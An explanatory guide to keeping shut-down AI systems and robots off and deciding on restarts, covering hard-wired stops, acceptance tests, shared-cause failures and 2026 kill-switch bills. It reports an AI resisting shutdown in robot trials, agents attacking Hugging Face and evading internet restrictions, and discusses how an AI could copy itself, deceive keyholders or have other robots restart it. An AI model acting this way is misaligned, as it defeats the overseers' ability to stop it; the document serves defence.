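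Robot computers are also becoming able to run general-purpose models. Nvidia's Jetson Thor, a robot computer that went on sale in August 2025, has 128 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold the 54-gigabyte model from Palisade's replication tests, though the model might run slowly. An agent with access to a robot's computer could therefore install a model there before anyone cut the link to the server room, so the search for copies has to include the robots. Secure boot, which Intel's *Security* lists among the features of its mobile-robot platform, would not necessarily detect an added weight file.

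**Stop buttons that depend on software.** On some robots, the stop button only sends a message to the control computer, where a program has to act on it. A crash or a software change can disable such a button. Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!* reports that an AI system controlling a robot dog interfered with its shutdown in 3 of 10 physical trials and 52 of 100 simulated ones. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, however, attributes earlier results of this kind, from tests without robots, to ambiguous instructions. Whatever the cause, the remedy is to wire the button to the motor circuit so that it works without software.

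### When removing the power is dangerous

Safe torque off makes a wheeled robot on a level floor harmless within seconds, but a two-legged robot falls without torque because its motors must constantly correct its balance. The top of a rigid 1.7-metre rod toppling from upright hits the floor at about 7 metres per second. A robot whose knees fold would probably land more slowly, but at 60 or 70 kilograms it could still badly injure someone beside it.

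Cutting power can also make a raised arm fall onto a person working underneath, or make its gripper drop a part. A part that falls 2 metres lands at about 6 metres per second. Many industrial arms have brakes that electricity holds open and springs close when the power is cut, which locks the joints. Some other equipment needs power to stay safe. For example, ISO 13850 notes that magnetic chucks, which hold a workpiece by magnetism, may have to keep running during an emergency stop.

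The same standard says an emergency stop must create no additional hazards, and that nobody should have to weigh the consequences before pressing the button. A humanoid that collapses when someone presses its button can easily violate both requirements. A person who sees a colleague standing next to the robot may hesitate to press it, and the delay could cause more harm than the fall.

A category 1 stop offers a partial solution. Pressing the button commands the robot to kneel or sit and starts a timer in a separate safety circuit. When the timer runs out, after two seconds for example, the circuit triggers safe torque off whether or not the robot has finished. But the robot's own computer has to carry out the descent. If that computer is faulty or someone has tampered with it, a robot moving at 1.5 metres per second could walk up to 3 metres in those two seconds before it loses power and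 falls. A shorter timer would reduce that distance but also give the robot less time to sit down.

A second computer used only to lower the robot safely would remove some of that dependence. It would need its own working sensors and control of the motors, so it would be more complicated than a relay and could fail in more ways. In a laboratory, an overhead frame and harness can catch the robot, so operators can cut power immediately. This works well for testing an untrusted system, but not for a robot that has to walk around a warehouse.

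In a planned shutdown, the operator has time to prevent a fall. The operator can have the robot lie down and lower its arms to their resting position, and can then support anything that gravity could still move. The next steps are to cut the motor power, shut down the computer and remove the battery. Spring-applied brakes shouldn't be the only thing holding a heavy arm for months, since someone may release them by hand. ISO 14118 requires people to dissipate or restrain energy stored in raised parts, and a mechanical pin or a solid stand restrains it without power.

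### What the humanoid standards cover so far

The published standards leave a gap for humanoids in factories. According to the proposal for a new standard, which ISO circulated before the work began, ISO 10218 doesn't address the risks of moving around, the standard for driverless trucks excludes robots with actively controlled balance, and the service-robot standard doesn't apply in industry. The proposal says companies were already using such robots despite this gap.

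ISO is drafting a standard, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* (ISO 25785-1), for robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. It defines them by that property rather than by shape, so it includes four-legged robots and machines that balance on wheels. In June 2026 it was still a committee draft.

ZDNet Korea's *"휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화* reports that Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the US-based Association for Advancing Automation, told a conference in Seoul that falls after a loss of power are among the new hazards the ISO safety standard for humanoid robots has to address. More than 120 experts from 17 countries are working on the standard and aim to publish it in about May 2028. Until then, buyers have to ask each manufacturer what its robot does when it loses power.

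The draft applies only to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public. A humanoid that helps in a home or a shop would come under ISO's service-robot standard, whose revision, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, had reached the final approval stage by June 2026. The industrial draft also excludes robots whose speed and direction a person controls entirely remotely, so the same robot body could fall inside or outside its scope depending on whether an AI system or a person is driving it.

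According to The Robot Report, a study group of the engineering association IEEE wants more specific rules, with measurable definitions of stability, tests for robots that balance actively, and standards for how they respond to a fall. An operator could use those tests to judge how dangerous a power cut is. Preventing an unauthorised restart is a separate requirement, because a robot that falls safely could still switch itself on at its dock.

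### A second robot at the switch

ISO 13850 requires an intentional human action to reset an emergency stop, but an ordinary push button responds to any sufficient force. A robot with a gripper could rotate the Guardian's stop buttons an eighth of a turn, press "Restart" and then press "CPU Start". These movements are simpler than a battery swap, though doing them reliably on an unfamiliar robot is harder than repeating a rehearsed task.

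A robot might also insert a smartcard and type the PIN, if it had both. With an electrically conductive fingertip, it might activate a token that requires a touch. The best defence is therefore to keep the card and the switch apart. Key holders should take their cards with them, and the key to the motor circuit shouldn't hang beside the robot.

A second robot could also restart the first by accident. If told to return every machine to its charging place, it might push a stopped robot onto a dock. This is more serious if both robots run the same model, because people believe the system is off while a copy of it is already running in a robot with hands.

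Access rules usually list only people, so they should be extended to cover machines. The room should be off limits to any robot that could press, turn, push or carry something, including cleaning robots and remotely operated carts. Telepresence robots without arms should also stay out, since they could be used to ask a passer-by to press the button. If a robot has to enter for maintenance, someone should accompany it and hold a hard-wired stop for its motors.

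Many buildings have networked locks and lifts that delivery robots can operate, and an AI agent with access to the building's system could operate them for any robot. A mechanical lock prevents this if a person keeps the key, though a strong robot might still force a light door. In a warehouse where robots work all day, it's usually easier to lock the stopped robot in a steel cage than to keep other robots away from it. Its battery and dock should be locked in a separate place outside the cage.

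## Testing the safeguards and deciding on a restart

An operator who has locked the breaker, isolated the management controllers and handed out smartcards has good reasons to expect a system to stay off, but someone has to try to start it to find out whether it will. Many organisations haven't run such a test even for the simpler task of stopping an agent. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* reports that a survey of 459 security and compliance professionals by the software company Kiteworks found that 79% of organisations had no tested way to shut down an active AI agent in real time. Kiteworks sells security products, so it benefits from alarming results, but it had forecast only 60%.

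### An acceptance test for one server

The tester should first remove the disks that hold the model, lock them away, and install a test disk in their place. The test disk holds a harmless file encrypted the same way as the weights, so if a safeguard fails, the server opens that file instead of starting the model. The server should be on an isolated test network, and the tester should be someone who didn't install the safeguards.

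A refusal is weak evidence that a safeguard works unless the same test can also succeed. If the tester mistypes the network address in a wake message, the server stays off whether or not Wake-on-LAN is disabled. The tester should therefore first use the same method to wake a similar machine with Wake-on-LAN enabled. Likewise, the tester should confirm that a valid new approval opens the test file before counting any refusal as a pass, because a crashed key server refuses every request.

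| Safeguard | Test | Pass | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting for returning mains | Cut the mains, restore them and watch for 24 hours | The server stays in soft off | Fans start, or the controller logs a power-on |
| Disabled wake sources | Send a wake message from the same network | The server stays in soft off | The server starts |
| Isolated management controller | Try to reach it from an ordinary computer, then log in from the management network with a revoked account | No connection, then a refused login | A login page, or an accepted password |
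| Firmware protection | Read the flash chip with an external reader | The code matches the manufacturer's image | Any unexplained difference |
| Single-use approval | Present the approval from an earlier test start | The file stays encrypted and the key server logs a refusal | The file opens |
| Smartcard quorum | Request a start with no card, then with one card too few | Both requests fail | The file opens |
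| No running copies | Send a request to every address that served the model, and search cluster and cloud accounts | Nothing answers, and no model server is running | A reply, or a busy AI chip that nobody can explain |
| Locked supply | Lock the breaker again, press the power button and measure every cord | No response and no voltage | A light, a fan or a live second cord |

Some failures take time to appear. A 24-hour watch can miss a clock alarm set for a later date, so the tester also has to read the alarm settings. Cluster software can take a while to replace a missing copy, so the tester should repeat the search for copies after an hour, a day and a week, with the real system still shut down.

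The operator tests the locked power supply last because the other tests need power. This test is the try-out step from the lockout procedure. If the operator reinstalls the original disks, they should repeat it afterward.

### An acceptance test for one robot

A robot needs a stand or harness that can hold it if its motors lose power, and everyone should stay out of its reach. The AI system's software should be removed from the robot's computer and replaced with a simple test program that moves one joint slowly.

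| Safeguard | Test | Pass | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard-wired stop | Freeze the test program while the joint is moving, then press the stop button | The motors lose power | The motors stay live |
| Reset without movement | Release and reset the stop while the program is still commanding movement | The joint stays still until a new start command | The joint moves on reset |
| Lost-link watchdog | Disconnect the control link during movement, then reconnect it | The joint stops in time and stays still | It keeps moving, or resumes on reconnection |
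| Separate motor key | Command movement with the key removed | Nothing moves | Any joint moves |
| Boot authorisation | Start the computer without a card, then with an old approval | The test file stays encrypted both times | The file opens |
| Shutdown at the dock | Shut the robot down, place it on a powered dock, and cut and restore the dock's supply | The robot stays off | It starts, or appears on a network |
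| Battery removal | Remove every battery and look for lights and radio signals | None | A signal from a second power source |
| No local copy | Connect the robot's storage to a clean computer and search it | No model weights | A large file that nobody can identify |

If one row fails, the tester should repair the fault and run the whole table again. For example, a firmware update that fixes a faulty permission check can also reset the wake settings to their defaults. The tests are also worth repeating after any change to the hardware or firmware, and whenever a new person takes over a lock or a card.

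### Why layers do not simply multiply

Suppose an unwanted start has to get past three safeguards, each of which fails once in 100 attempts. If the failures are independent, all three fail together with probability 0.01³, or one in a million.

Now suppose that a tenth of each safeguard's failures come from a single cause that defeats all three at once. That cause alone has a probability of 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, or one in 1,000. Reliability engineers use a formula called the beta-factor model for this:

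*P* ≈ *βp* + ((1 − *β*)*p*)^*n*

Here *p* is the chance that one safeguard fails, *β* is the fraction of failures with a shared cause, and *n* is the number of safeguards. With these figures, the first term is 0.001 and the second is about 0.0000007, so nearly all the risk comes from failures with a shared cause.

Adding a fourth safeguard with the same weakness shrinks only the second term, so the risk stays at about one in 1,000. Adding one that the shared cause cannot affect, and that fails once in 100 attempts, lowers the risk to about one in 100,000. An operator with money for one more layer should choose the one that has least in common with the existing safeguards, even if it is less sophisticated.

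The acceptance test won't reveal most shared causes of failure, because each row tests one safeguard while the others are working normally. It also can't confirm very low failure rates. After 300 independent attempts with no failures, a tester can be 95% confident that the rate is below about one in 100. Confirming a rate of one in a million would take about three million attempts, so anyone who quotes that figure for a set of safeguards has probably multiplied the individual failure rates, assuming the safeguards fail independently.

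A better way to find shared causes is to list, for each safeguard, every account, supplier and person able to defeat it, then look for names that appear more than once.

If the same administrator account can change firmware settings, log in to management controllers and edit the list of accepted smartcards, anyone who obtains it can undo all three safeguards within a few hours. Splitting these permissions between accounts helps only if no master account can use or reassign all of them.

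AMI provides both start-up firmware and management-controller firmware, so two layers of a server that look separate can depend on the same company. A stolen signing key or a bad update could affect both. A mechanical lock on the breaker is a useful addition to the electronic safeguards because it contains no firmware.

A false story that convinces every cardholder defeats the quorum. It also defeats other safeguards if the same people hold the breaker key and judge the test results. If the building's electrical staff, who report to a different manager, hold the breaker key instead, a deceiver must convince a second group.

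### Who may ask for a restart, and who decides

Even safeguards that work perfectly allow a restart if the right people approve it. The operator should therefore write rules for that decision before the shutdown, when nobody is losing money from downtime yet.

A named person should make the restart request and explain what the system is needed for. An AI agent can report that a service is down, but it shouldn't be able to file the request, because software can submit a new version every hour until somebody approves one. The cardholders decide, and the requester should have no vote. At least one cardholder should work outside the part of the organisation harmed by the outage.

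Before signing, the cardholders should have evidence on five points.

1. **The original fault.** Investigators can explain why the system was shut down and what has changed since. A test that reproduces the fault should fail on the old configuration and pass on the new one.
2. **What will start.** The hashes of the firmware, software and weights match the records made at shutdown, or someone has documented each change.
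3. **Other copies.** The search has accounted for every known copy of the weights.
4. **The safeguards.** The acceptance test has passed since the last change to the machine.
5. **The next shutdown.** Someone has shown that they can stop the system again, and how long it takes.

If evidence is missing, the system stays off. A cardholder who doesn't reply hasn't agreed.

The log should record the request, the evidence, the signed approval and the limits on the start. It should also name anyone who refused and include failed requests. Three requests for the same server with three different reasons may indicate deception, but nobody will notice the pattern if the log contains only successful requests. The log should be kept on storage that the restarted system cannot write to.

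A first start doesn't have to restore everything. The operator can widen the system's access in stages, with a new approval for each.

| Stage | What runs | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The machine, without the weights | No network |
| 2 | One copy of the model, without tools | A person types every input; two hours |
| 3 | The same copy, with tools in a simulated environment | No outside connection; one day |
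| 4 | The model on its real task | A few users, restricted permissions and a set end date |

In the second stage, a timer in the power supply can enforce the two-hour limit without relying on the server's software. The timer should need to be reset by hand, and the server should be set to stay off when power returns. Good behaviour in this stage is weak evidence that the model will behave well in the third, because it doesn't yet have tools to misuse.

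### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI made several decisions of this kind after its agents attacked Hugging Face. In August it announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for models it was preparing to release. According to its September post *Path to Astra*, it held back its largest planned run until 28 August.

On 20 September, 23 days after that run began, an agent in a training run got around internet restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and said it would pause all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. The incident shows that fixing the faults behind one incident doesn't rule out another soon afterwards, which is a reason to restart in stages. It doesn't prove that the August restart was a mistake, since the agent may have belonged to a different run.

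The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards in place. Under that standard, the company that bears the cost of the pause also decides when to end it. OpenAI has also called for safety cases before frontier training runs continue. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Outsiders can check a written argument more easily than a company's confidence, if they can see the evidence and someone has the power to reject the argument.

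A pause in training usually leaves the computers switched on, so these cases show only how a company decides to resume.

### What the AI Kill Switch Act leaves open

The *AI Kill Switch Act*, H.R. 9917, is the most detailed US proposal for compulsory shutdowns. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. It would require large AI companies to keep the technical ability to stop a model from answering, cut off its users and shut it down. According to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, the company would carry out an order from the Department of Homeland Security, and the government would have no switch of its own.

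The department could issue an order after a "covered incident". Examples include a system sabotaging an instruction to shut down, or unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and operating records, notify users where feasible, and confirm that it had carried out the order. The department would then verify this through an audit, inspection or other forensic review.

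The bill doesn't specify who may authorise a restart, how long an order lasts or what conditions would end it. A company could petition for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force meanwhile, and the petition would fail if the department didn't answer within five days. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. These are sensible ways to challenge a mistaken order, and the system stays off by default. But a company that accepted the order and repaired the fault three months later would have missed both deadlines. The department could presumably withdraw its order, but the bill doesn't specify what evidence it should require.

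Two other gaps affect whether a system stays off. The bill doesn't define "shut down", so a company might comply by stopping the model's software on machines that remain powered. It also doesn't specify how to store the preserved weights, so a company could keep them unencrypted. The department could address both gaps in its rules. For example, it could require companies to encrypt the preserved weights under keys that a quorum holds.

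Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) questions whether the bill would cover an incident like the one at Hugging Face. The bill covers only incidents that occur outside structured testing, and that attack began during an internal test. On 26 November 2026 the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended on 3 January.

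### The Senate bill and California's proposal

A simpler proposal, the AI Emergency Button Act from John Kennedy, a Republican senator from Louisiana, would require anyone selling an advanced model in the United States to build in a kill switch controlled by the company. According to News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), Kennedy sought unanimous consent on 16 September to speed the bill through, and Rand Paul of Kentucky objected. Paul worried that an open-ended rule could cover search engines and software that checks prescriptions, and proposed a committee to study the risks instead. His objection prevented quick passage but did not defeat the bill. Tom Kean Jr, a New Jersey Republican, introduced a bill of the same name in the House eight days later.

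California has gone further into what happens after a shutdown. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers of certain powerful models to be able to shut them down completely. In September 2026 he ordered a new review, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*. State officials consulted four outside experts, and the resulting recommendations appeared in November. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarises the recommendations, one of which would let the state order an immediate emergency shutdown.

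The state would use this power only if a developer couldn't or wouldn't contain the danger. Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات* adds that independent organisations would periodically test whether a model could resist shutdown or copy itself to other servers. These tests would be a useful addition to the House bill, which requires an audit only after a company confirms that it has carried out an order.

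UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that officials would rescind a shutdown order once the imminent danger had passed, and would investigate after every order. Shutting a model down may itself end the imminent danger, so a literal reading of this rule could allow a restart as soon as the shutdown succeeded. It would be safer to require evidence that the danger won't return when the model runs again. Legislators could also require officials to finish the investigation before they lift the order.

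Someone independent would have to judge that evidence. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* quotes Rif Saurous of METR, which evaluates AI models, telling a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies. The recommendations suggest the state could assign auditors to companies, which would weaken the auditors' commercial incentive to please them.

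None of this was law by late November. Saxena reports in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* that Newsom had drafted legislation and wanted it passed before he left office. Legislators were due back on 7 December. Newsom's elected successor, Xavier Becerra, has also promised to pursue a shutdown power.

### The pressure to switch back on

A shutdown visibly costs money every day, but the harm it prevents may never become apparent. If a model earns $500 million a year, the minimum for a company to come under the House bill, each day off costs about $1.4 million in revenue, and a ten-day investigation about $14 million.

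If skipping the investigation could lead to an incident causing $100 million in damage, waiting saves money only if it lowers the chance of that incident by at least 14 percentage points. For $1 billion in damage, one of the thresholds for catastrophic risk in California law, the figure is 1.4 points. But if the company expected to pay only a tenth of the $1 billion, waiting would make financial sense for the company only if it lowered the chance by at least 14 points. A manager can therefore reasonably argue for restarting early based on the company's own finances, while the people who would bear the rest of the damage would want to wait.

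Fines narrow this difference only for some companies. The House bill's maximum penalty for disobeying an emergency order is $20 million a day, and a model with annual revenue above about $7.3 billion brings in more than that each day. The fine alone might not keep such a model off, although revenue isn't profit, and the department could also refer the case to the Attorney General, who could seek a court order.

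Long outages also harm people outside the company, and these harms are not counted in the revenue figure. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio told ITPro that losing a model could disrupt businesses overnight. Darren Guccione of Keeper Security pointed out that smaller companies are more likely to depend on a single model. If a hospital relies on a model to sort urgent scans, keeping it off for another week may delay treatment. The cardholders should treat such harms as a serious reason not to leave a system off indefinitely on a vague suspicion.

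The argument for restarting the same system is weaker if something else can do its work. The House bill asks the department to consider moving dependent services to a backup or an earlier version of the model. Guccione recommends that companies list which processes use each model and plan how to keep those processes running without it. Hospital staff could then sort scans by hand or use another supplier's software while the investigation continues. An earlier version of the same model is a less certain substitute because it may have the same fault.

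Operators may also delay a shutdown if they fear that nobody will ever agree to reverse it. A fixed review date can reduce that fear. For instance, the rules could require the cardholders to meet 72 hours after any shutdown and examine whatever evidence exists. If the evidence isn't enough to justify a restart, the system stays off, and the cardholders record what is missing and set the next review date.
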